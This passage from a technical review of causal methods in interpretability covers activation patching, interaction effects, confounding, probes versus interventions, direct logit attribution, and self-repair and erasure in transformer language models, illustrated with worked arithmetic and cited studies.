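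Mueller illustrates what can be missed by ignoring local connections with Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier work had decomposed its layers into sparse features (learned units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing) and kept only those that affected the final answer. The resulting circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into it. When Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's activation, he found features for particular numbers in the first layer, for lists of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences after that. These steps explain how the model recognises a sequence, but the test on the final answer had left them out.

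This is a single case study, and Mueller assigned the features' explanations by hand, so it shows that such omissions occur but not how often. One feature responded to citations in square brackets, which probably reflects the particular texts in the sample. Including every local connection would produce circuits too large to understand. Mueller concludes that the counterfactual theory is still the most useful one for networks, because the alternatives either confuse causes with correlations or are hard to apply, and because researchers can carry out any counterfactual they can describe.

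### Removing the interaction or reporting it

If single patches mix a component's own effect with an interaction (INT), one response is to try to remove the interaction. Many circuit studies aim for a description in which each component has its own role, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues say that anyone who wants a truly modular description has to explain and control for INT. Only a search over all combinations of components is guaranteed to do this, and large models have too many combinations to search.

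The easier ways of removing INT also have drawbacks. Using only the PIE removes INT from the score, but it gives a score near zero to any component that works only in combination with others, such as the duplicate token heads. Choosing prompts that differ very little makes INT small, but the patch tests only the components that respond to that small difference.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue the opposite, that the interaction is informative and researchers should interpret it. Their main example contrasts acid reflux with radiation. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. The mediator does harm only while the exposure continues, so the effect is pure interaction. Radiation can permanently damage the gonads and cause infertility long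 after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. The difference matters to a doctor because stopping the exposure helps in the first case but comes too late in the second. Their examples are hypothetical simplifications with yes-or-no variables, but the distinction applies directly to an AND gate, where the component matters only while the rest of the clean prompt is present.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues side with Ikram and VanderWeele, and the argument for reporting NIE, PIE and INT seems stronger. The NIE measures what a network would lose on its normal inputs without a component, while the PIE measures how far inserting the component's value into other contexts would produce a behaviour. INT is the error from using one in place of the other. Reporting all three takes one extra run per component and discards nothing.

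Interpreting INT takes more caution than measuring it. In GPT-2 small, INT is positive both for the duplicate token heads, which help with the task only when other heads are working normally, and for the negative name movers, which reduce the score of the correct name. INT alone therefore can't separate the two groups, but the PIE can, because it is near zero for the duplicate token heads and clearly negative for the negative name movers. INT also measures a component's interaction with its whole bypass, so a large value shows that the component's effect depends on something else in the network but doesn't identify which part.

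## Reading unmodified runs: confounding, probes and direct logit attribution

Noising and denoising both require a researcher to overwrite part of the network. Much interpretability work instead uses ordinary runs, which already give the value of every component. Researchers can record activations over thousands of prompts and look for those that predict the output. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the activations. They can also multiply a component's output by the network's final matrix to see which words it makes more likely, a method known as direct logit attribution. Correlations and probes show what information a component contains. Direct logit attribution measures a causal effect without an intervention, but only along the direct route from the component to the output.

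### The prompt as a common cause

Two variables are confounded when a third variable causes both, so that they correlate even if neither affects the other. In a neural network, the prompt determines every activation and the output. Any component that responds to the same property of the prompt as the output does will therefore correlate with the output, even if the component has no effect on it.

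Suppose a set of prompts has either "Mary" or "John" as the right answer, and let $n$ be 1 for Mary and −1 for John. Two heads, P and Q, both copy the name to the last position, but they add it to different directions of the residual stream. A later head R takes P's direction as input and adds $2n$ to the logit difference $y$ (Mary minus John). No later component responds to Q's direction, which has no effect on the logits either. Then

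$$p = q = n, \qquad r = 2p, \qquad y = r$$

Across these prompts, $p$ and $q$ both correlate perfectly with $y$. But in a prompt with the answer Mary, setting $q$ to −1 leaves $y$ at 2. Setting $p$ to −1 instead changes $y$ to −2.

Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does regression, because $y = 2p$, $y = 2q$ and $y = p + q$ all fit the data exactly. A prompt on which the heads disagree would help. For example, Q might copy the first name in the sentence, and every prompt so far might have put the right answer first. Reversing the names would then show that $y$ follows P. This only works if the heads differ on some prompt and the researcher thinks to try it. If P and Q give the same value on every possible prompt, recorded activations can never separate them.

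The same ambiguity affects claims about safety-relevant behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both this layer and the refusal.

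### What an intervention removes

Setting a component to a chosen value removes its dependence on the prompt. McGrath and colleagues describe this as deleting the arrows that lead into the component in the causal graph. If the researcher then compares the altered run with an unmodified run on the same prompt, every difference between them results from the intervention, so ordinary confounding doesn't affect the measured total effect of that component.

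Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should list their assumptions for readers, as economists do when they make causal claims. For activation patching, the assumptions they list include that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They judged that eight of the ten fully or partly substituted a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, for an explanation of why the evidence supported the causal claim.

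The audit is weaker than the argument because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, only one person coded them, and, as they say themselves, the counts can't estimate how common the practice is. Two other people coded 30 papers, but from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly establish whether the main text contains a particular section. The comparison with economics also needs a qualification. Interpretability researchers can rerun the network, so they need no such assumptions to measure the total effect of a patch. Their result is correct for that patch, prompt and measure even if dozens of other pathways exist. They do need the assumptions to claim that they have found the mechanism.

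Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. If refusal changes when researchers change the activations, that supports the claim that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model.

### Prompts that differ in several ways

The intervention also does not identify which property of the prompt mattered, because patching inserts everything the component encodes about the other prompt. If the two prompts differ in three respects and the component encodes all three, the patch changes all three at once.

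The IOI experiments have this problem because the unrelated names in the corrupted prompts changed who was mentioned and also removed the repetition. If patching from such a prompt lowers the logit difference, either change could be the cause, so Wang and colleagues needed separate tests of name and position information to tell the two apart. Separating two properties requires a pair of prompts that differ in one and share the other. With $k$ yes-or-no properties, covering every combination requires $2^k$ kinds of prompt.

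Sometimes the property of interest can't change without changing something else. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studied whether models distinguish predicates that apply to each member of a group from those that may apply only to the group as a whole. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed. "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" less reliably implies that Mia pushed a rock, because they may have pushed it together. The models were given such pairs of sentences and had to judge whether the second follows from the first.

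Ban and colleagues worried that the models might rely on word overlap, since every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Swapping the predicate in both sentences keeps the overlap constant, so a model that used nothing else would show no effect. They defined the total effect as

$$TE = \log \frac{\text{Odds}(\text{non-entailment} \mid \text{ambiguous predicate})}{\text{Odds}(\text{non-entailment} \mid \text{distributive predicate})}$$

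The log odds could show changes that did not appear in the models' final answers. In every case, five of the six models judged that the second sentence followed, and the sixth did so in nearly every case.

The design rules out word overlap as an explanation. Ban and colleagues also treat a significantly positive effect as evidence of some understanding of distributivity. This doesn't follow as easily, because swapping "laughed" for "pushed a rock" changes the event, the length of the sentence and how often the words occur in training text. They sampled the replacement predicates at random, which averages out the peculiarities of single words but wouldn't average out any difference shared by most of the ambiguous predicates.

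Recent work on finding directions for concepts runs into the same limit. *Steering by Influence* (2026) reports that a single prompt-completion pair gives a direction that also reflects the particular words used, so it averages over many contrasting examples. Averaging works when the unwanted differences vary from pair to pair. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used about 250 contrasting pairs for each of 17 concepts, and human reviewers still judged the pairs for three concepts to be a poor match for the named concept. A probe's accuracy could not have revealed this, because a probe can separate two groups of texts perfectly whatever distinguishes them.

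Joshi and colleagues point out that if two features, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, a method can recover their combination but neither one separately. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because the request is toxic or because it mentions a demographic group. If every toxic prompt in the dataset mentioned such a group and no harmless prompt did, patching would give the same result in both cases. The difference matters in practice because only a model that responds to toxicity is likely to behave well on new requests.

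### What a probe decodes and what the network uses

Probes became popular when language models grew too large to inspect neuron by neuron. A researcher labels words by some property, such as part of speech, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether high accuracy also shows that the network uses the information, by removing what the probe had found and measuring how much the network's predictions worsened.

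They studied BERT, a 2018 model from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. For one direction $w$, the deletion is

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

where $h$ is the activation vector. They repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of words correctly. That figure is so high because these runs left the word to be predicted visible in the input.

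| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
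| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but deleting that information made word prediction very slightly better. A probe could also decode coarse part of speech, and deleting that information lowered word-prediction accuracy by about 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions.

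The drop from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that these relations were important for word prediction. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations at random already lowered accuracy to 12%, so most of the damage would have occurred whatever the removed directions encoded. Elazar and colleagues also reported no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but with only six properties, their test could have detected only a very strong one.

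"Unused" here again means only that the final word-prediction step doesn't use the information, because these deletions took place after the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and deleted phrase boundaries from earlier layers, deletions in the middle layers did the most damage. The network may therefore have stopped using the boundaries by the last layer, even though they remain in the activations. Under the same conditions, deleting coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the end of the network.

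Elazar and colleagues warned that the classifiers might rely on anything correlated with a label, so a deletion could remove more than the property of interest. To test for this, they gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered for most properties but not for grammatical relations. To address this weakness, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two more precise removal methods. Mean projection needs only one direction per label, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

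Activation patching gives another way to compare the information present in a model with the information it uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token, CLS, from which it produces its answer. They probed each kind of token for the total count and patched tokens between images with different counts.

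| Token and depth | Can a probe find the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

Object tokens in the final layers are like head Q in the earlier example. They contain the count, but it has little or no effect on the answer from there. Middle-layer object tokens show the opposite error, where a probe scores poorly on tokens that do affect the answer. A linear probe on one token finds only what that token encodes linearly, so a poor score isn't evidence that the token is unimportant. Patching these tokens changed the answer, though by inexact amounts. Patching an object token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the model's answer to two but never to three. Huang and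 Chang suggest that CLS has no effect in the middle layers because attention is still adding information to it from the objects, though they call this account preliminary.

A similar mismatch appears in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, while interventions had by far the clearest effect at layer 5. Because the probe's accuracy was the same at every layer, it could not have been used to identify the important one.

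Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a single probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into sparse features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both measures flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Deleting 54 features that ranked highly on both measures flipped 27%.

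Part of this gap comes from the method. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so we should expect deleting them to have a larger effect. The probe ranking also ignored how active each feature was, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. When they took activity into account, deleting the features chosen from the probe flipped 17.6% of answers. On held-out data, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The study is good evidence that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses, but it doesn't show that most of what the probe detects is irrelevant.

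This distinction is now standard in reviews. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, and notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies the same caution to models that reason in their activations instead of in text, where researchers have often supported claims about the reasoning with decoded patterns alone.

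### Deriving direct logit attribution

Probes can't establish that a model uses the information in an activation, because they don't measure what later components do with it. In the final step of a transformer, however, the function from the last residual stream to the logits is known and almost linear, so a researcher can calculate how the logits would change if one component's output were missing from that stream.

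The derivation starts from the residual stream $z$ at the last position, after the last layer. It is the sum of the initial embedding $e$ and every component's output $c_i$:

$$z = e + \sum_i c_i$$

Let $w_y$ be the column of $GW_U$ (the learned scaling times the final matrix) that belongs to the word $y$. With the normalisation scale $\sigma(z)$, the logit of $y$ is

$$\text{logit}_y = \frac{z \cdot w_y}{\sigma(z)}$$

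Now fix $\sigma$ at the value it had in the ordinary run. The logit becomes a sum with one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_y = \frac{e \cdot w_y}{\sigma} + \sum_i A_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{c_i \cdot w_y}{\sigma}$$

$A_i$ is the direct logit attribution of component $i$. To connect it with the direct effect, replace $c_i$ with another value $\tilde{c}_i$ and hold every other component at its original output. All the other terms cancel when the original logit is subtracted, which leaves

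$$DE_i = \frac{(\tilde{c}_i - c_i) \cdot w_y}{\sigma}$$

For zero ablation, $\tilde{c}_i = 0$, so $DE_i = -A_i$. The sign is reversed because ablation removes the contribution. McGrath and colleagues write the direct effect and the attribution as equal, but their definitions give opposite signs. For resample ablation, the direct effect also includes the replacement's projection, which is usually close to zero if the replacement comes from an unrelated prompt.

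For example, suppose the stream has two entries, $z = (7, 1)$. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. If $w_y = (5, 0)$, the logit is $35/5 = 7$. A component that contributed $(6, 0)$ has an attribution of $30/5 = 6$, and the rest of the network supplies the remaining 1. Removing the component lowers the logit from 7 to 1 if $\sigma$ is held fixed, but only to 5 if $\sigma$ is recalculated.

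*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives the same result for LayerNorm, the normalisation used in GPT-2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, a linear step that a researcher can absorb into the matrix. Rushing and Nanda centre the logits so that they average zero, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The logit difference replaces $w_y$ with $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ and needs no centring.

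Researchers still use the method because it scores every component from a single run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies it with the scale fixed in this way and describes the result as an approximation.

### What the projection leaves out

Direct logit attribution can't detect effects that pass through later components. In the example with heads P, Q and R, it gives the whole score to R:

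| Head | Probe accuracy for the name | Change in $y$ when the head's value switches from Mary to John | Direct logit attribution to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | −4 | 0 |
| Q | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| R | 100% | −4 | 2 |

P and Q look identical to the probe and to the projection. Only the intervention shows that the answer depends on P.

A high attribution can also mislead, because the projection treats a component's output as though it stayed in the residual stream until the end, but later components may cancel it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ was present in the stream $a$ at each point, using the ratio $a \cdot b / \|b\|^2$. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 after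 the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer were adding roughly the negative of head 0.2's output.

To check that these six heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the six heads copy information from. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. Over 30 samples of training text, the part of the six heads' attribution that came from head 0.2 offset an average of about 61% of head 0.2's own attribution.

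Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the attribution would be most misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Head 0.2 had a substantial attribution favouring "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, its attribution hardly changed. The head evidently favoured "bottom" whatever the prompt, so its attribution was not evidence of how the model had worked out the answer. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of the four other heads they tested.

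Direct logit attribution still adds up correctly in this example, because head 0.2 does have that direct effect and the heads that cancel it have negative attributions. The mistake is to treat one term in the sum as the component's net contribution. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a fixed preference for one word tends to average out. They also recommend adding activation patching to capture indirect effects. They studied one head in one small model and chose the words to suit that head, so the example doesn't show how often attributions are misleading.

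McGrath and colleagues tested this more broadly by comparing the projection of each layer's output with the effect of ablating that layer in their 7-billion-parameter model, over 1,209 factual prompts. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were almost nil, as expected if those layers mostly supply information to later ones. In most layers, however, the projection was larger than the effect of ablation for most prompts. McGrath and colleagues had expected the reverse, since ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and can also disrupt everything that depends on it. Consistent with this result, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) predicts that linear attribution will overstate the effect of removing a component, so it uses both methods.

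## Ablating one component at a time: self-repair and erasure

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer has, for most layers, a smaller effect than the layer's own direct contribution would predict, so some later part of the network must compensate. Later components may take over the ablated layer's function, or they may stop cancelling its output. The final normalisation may also rescale the logits while the components barely change. The three studies below found evidence for different effects among these, and the most recent one claims that a single mechanism explains most of them.

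### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues used prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, and the model has to complete the statement. For example, the correct completion of "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" is "baseball". They measured the centred logit of whichever word the model ranked highest.

For each prompt, they first ran the model unmodified and recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP on that logit. They then ablated one layer, let the rest of the network recompute, and recorded all the direct effects again. Layers before the ablated one can't change, so any difference in a later layer is a response to the ablation.

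In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, which had a large direct effect, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the predicted word's logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs lowered the logit in the unmodified run, which they call erasure, and lowered it less after the ablation. Weaker erasure raises the logit, as does the larger contribution from layer 20.

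To measure the response over all 1,209 prompts, they added up the changes. If $k$ is the ablated attention layer, the compensatory effect is

$$CE_k = \sum_{l>k} \Delta DE(a^l) + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta DE(m^l)$$

where $\Delta DE$ is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The MLP sum starts at layer $k$ itself because each MLP comes after the attention heads of its own layer. Suppose the ablated layer had contributed 2 to the logit, layer 20 rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and a late MLP goes from −1 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The network recovers 70% of the loss, and the total effect is −0.6 instead of −2.

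That percentage matches the real result in the middle layers, where the compensatory response was strongest and restored about 70% of the lost logit. In a regression of the compensatory effect on the ablated layer's direct effect, the slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers still lowered the logit on average.

The regression fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not its size, which is given by the slope. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect, but their own breakdown by layer type suggests a different explanation. After ablations early in the network, later attention layers contributed more to the response than MLPs did. By layer 22 the MLPs predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less, with hardly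 any attention layer taking over another's work.

The experiment ablates whole attention layers, which is coarse because each layer contains many heads that may do unrelated things, and ablating them all at once is a large disturbance. It also measures only direct effects on one word. If layer 20 also replaced information that later layers would have taken from layer 18, these measurements would not show it, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge.

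### Two ways to reach a total effect of zero

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that erasure and self-repair are different mechanisms with the same outcome. A component $x$ copies the input $u$, and a later component $f$ responds to it:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Two functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to 0. One is erasure, $f = -x$. The other is self-repair, where $f = 0$ if $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise.

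Let $u$ be 3. Under erasure, the unmodified run gives $3 - 3 = 0$ and the ablated run gives $0 + 0 = 0$. Under self-repair, the unmodified run gives $3 + 0 = 3$ and the ablated run gives $0 + 3 = 3$. In both cases, the ablation has a direct effect of −3, a compensatory effect of 3 through the later component, and a total effect of zero, so the compensatory effect can't distinguish erasure from self-repair. We can tell them apart by the later component's value in the unmodified run, which is −3 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

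Under erasure, $x$ has no influence on the output even in the unmodified run, because $f$ cancels whatever $x$ adds. Under self-repair, $x$ produces the whole output in the unmodified run, and $f$ matters only when $x$ fails.

A partial intervention also distinguishes self-repair from erasure. If the researcher sets $x$ to 1.5, erasure still gives $y = 0$, but the self-repair function adds the full 3 as soon as $x$ departs from $u$, so $y$ becomes 4.5. A real component is unlikely to overshoot like this, but the example shows why one complete removal is a poor test. Under complete removal, a response that grows in proportion to the loss can look identical to one that switches on all at once.

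### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also follows the removal of a single head, and whether it occurs outside narrow sets of factual or name-completion prompts. They used text from The Pile, a large collection of training data, and defined self-repair as the part of the logit change that the head's own direct effect does not account for:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{head}$$

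Both changes are the value after ablation minus the value before, and the logit is that of the word that actually comes next in the text. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair is negative when removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components work worse without the head. Breakage was typical of early layers.

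Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its value on unrelated text in seven models: three sizes of Pythia, three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the main comparison uses, for each head, the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed positive self-repair on those tokens, though the repair was incomplete on average.

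Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Later parts of the network repaired heads 22.11 and 20.6 on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, a large direct effect on a token did not predict a large loss when they ablated the head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the right word's logit. They conclude that no simple rule, such as "the network repairs 70% of every late head", fits the data, and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

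Because of this variation, McGrath and colleagues' 70% cannot reliably be used to convert a particular head's total effect into its direct effect. The figure is an average for whole layers on one kind of prompt.

### Repair by normalisation

Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, even though no head or MLP comes after them. Pythia models compute a layer's heads and its MLP in parallel from the same input, so only the final normalisation follows the last layer's heads. Direct logit attribution holds the scale of that normalisation fixed.

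As before, the right word's logit is $z \cdot w / \sigma$, where $z$ is the final residual stream, $w$ the word's vector and $\sigma$ the normalisation scale. Ablating a head in the last layer adds some vector $\delta$ to the stream and changes the scale to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{z \cdot w + \delta \cdot w}{\sigma'}$$

The product $z \cdot w$ equals $\sigma$ times the old logit. The change in the head's direct effect uses the old scale, so $\delta \cdot w$ equals $\sigma\, \Delta DE_{head}$. Substituting both and subtracting the old logit gives

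$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE_{head}$$

The first term is the rescaling of everything that was already in the logit. The second is the loss of the head, slightly magnified.

If the logit is 15, the scale ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02 and the direct-effect change is −0.5, the first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, whereas it would have fallen by 0.5 if the scale had not changed. Self-repair is the difference, 0.29, which is more than half the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output. The same formula gives the fall from 7 to 5 in the two-entry example of the previous section, where the scale dropped from 5 to 1.

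Subtracting $\Delta DE_{head}$ from both sides shows what the size of the repair depends on:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta DE_{head}\right)$$

A small percentage change in scale changes the whole remaining logit, which is usually much larger than any one head's contribution. The repair is positive whenever the ablation shrinks the scale and the remaining logit is positive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablations tend to shrink the scale because components often push the stream in similar directions. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others' shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text rarely lengthens it again.

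They tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, the scale shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word.

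This kind of repair affects studies that measure the logit of a single word more than studies that compare two plausible words, because with a logit difference the first term contains the difference instead of the full logit. On the IOI task, where GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, a scale ratio of 1.02 would add only about 0.07.

### Erasure neurons

Normalisation does not account for all of the repair, so Rushing and Nanda also looked inside the MLPs. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose direct effect rose the most. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct word's logit in the unmodified run and lowered it less after the ablation. The last MLP as a whole often raised the same logit strongly, so measuring only whole layers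 would have missed the erasure.

Their arithmetic example shows why this counts as repair. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, responding to it, subtracts $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ although the component's direct effect was $x$. The $0.7x$ difference is counted as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the ablated component's function.

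A few neurons often accounted for much of the change. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responsive neurons varied with the text. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

Picking out neurons after seeing which responded most makes the response look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that around 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel. The top neurons' shares can therefore add up to more than 100% of the repair. Not all of the responding neurons are erasers. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had a negative direct effect in the typical unmodified run, which suggests that other neurons in that model increase a contribution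 that was already positive or near zero.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the conclusion that self-repair has no single mechanism. They argue that earlier studies could not have found one because each ablation tests the network at only one level of the signal. At that level, a later component that switches on when the signal disappears may produce the same measurement as one that always responds in proportion to the signal. They propose varying the signal by degrees.

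They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) to judge factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail. They measured the logit margin between the right and wrong verdicts, using only the pairs that each model judged correctly (between 478 and 598 per model).

The units were also smaller than heads or layers. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the prompt, and one can split a head's weights into similar pieces. Ahmad and colleagues call each such piece a direction. They chose the directions to test from the weights alone, keeping those that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, mattered most. Setting the core to its value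 on the partner statement cut the total margin by 53% to 57%.

To define the dose, let $a$ be the core's value on the statement, $a'$ its value on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint of the two. Setting the core to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

The core has its ordinary value at $\lambda = 1$ and its partner's value at −1. At 0, its value supports neither verdict. Any ablation corresponds to some dose, though not necessarily the intended one. If the core is at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation then gives a dose of $(0-4)/(5-4) = -4$ on the true statement, which is four times the opposite signal, and $(0-4)/(3-4) = 4$ on the false statement, which is four times its own signal. Zero ablation seems to delete information, but here it adds a large amount. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but pairs whose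 two values are close together can still receive large doses.

With the core set to a given dose, the researchers measured what a later direction contributed in that altered network. They replaced the direction's value with the one it takes on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core by the same rule, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive number means that the direction supports the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, they report that this contribution follows a straight line:

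$$E_r(\lambda) = own_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $own_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how sensitive its contribution is to the core. They call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One of Gemma's neurons in layer 38 is a clear counterweight. Its contribution, summed over the two statements of a pair, was −2.1 in the unmodified model and +1.1 at a dose of −1. The largest changes that Ahmad and colleagues report, such as one in Qwen from −5.7 to +8.7, come from a dose of −7, far outside the values the core takes naturally. At a dose of −1, the same Qwen neuron's contribution was still negative, at −1.0.

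Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed the law, all of them counterweights. The ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to directions with readable vocabulary, because the researchers selected only those.

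### How far the straight line goes

The figure of 68 is evidence that the later directions respond to the core, but a component that switched on abruptly could also produce a reliable slope. In a separate test of whether the response follows a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the direction's full range, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Each line needed separate intercepts for true and false statements, and without them the prediction failed for Mistral. As Ahmad and colleagues say, the test shows a smooth response but does not rule out every other smooth curve. It does count against a sharp switch in the directions they tested.

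They conclude from the line that compensation is a fixed opposition already present in the unmodified model. On this account, a counterweight opposes the core on every run, and ablation removes the core. This is erasure in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, with $f = -x$.

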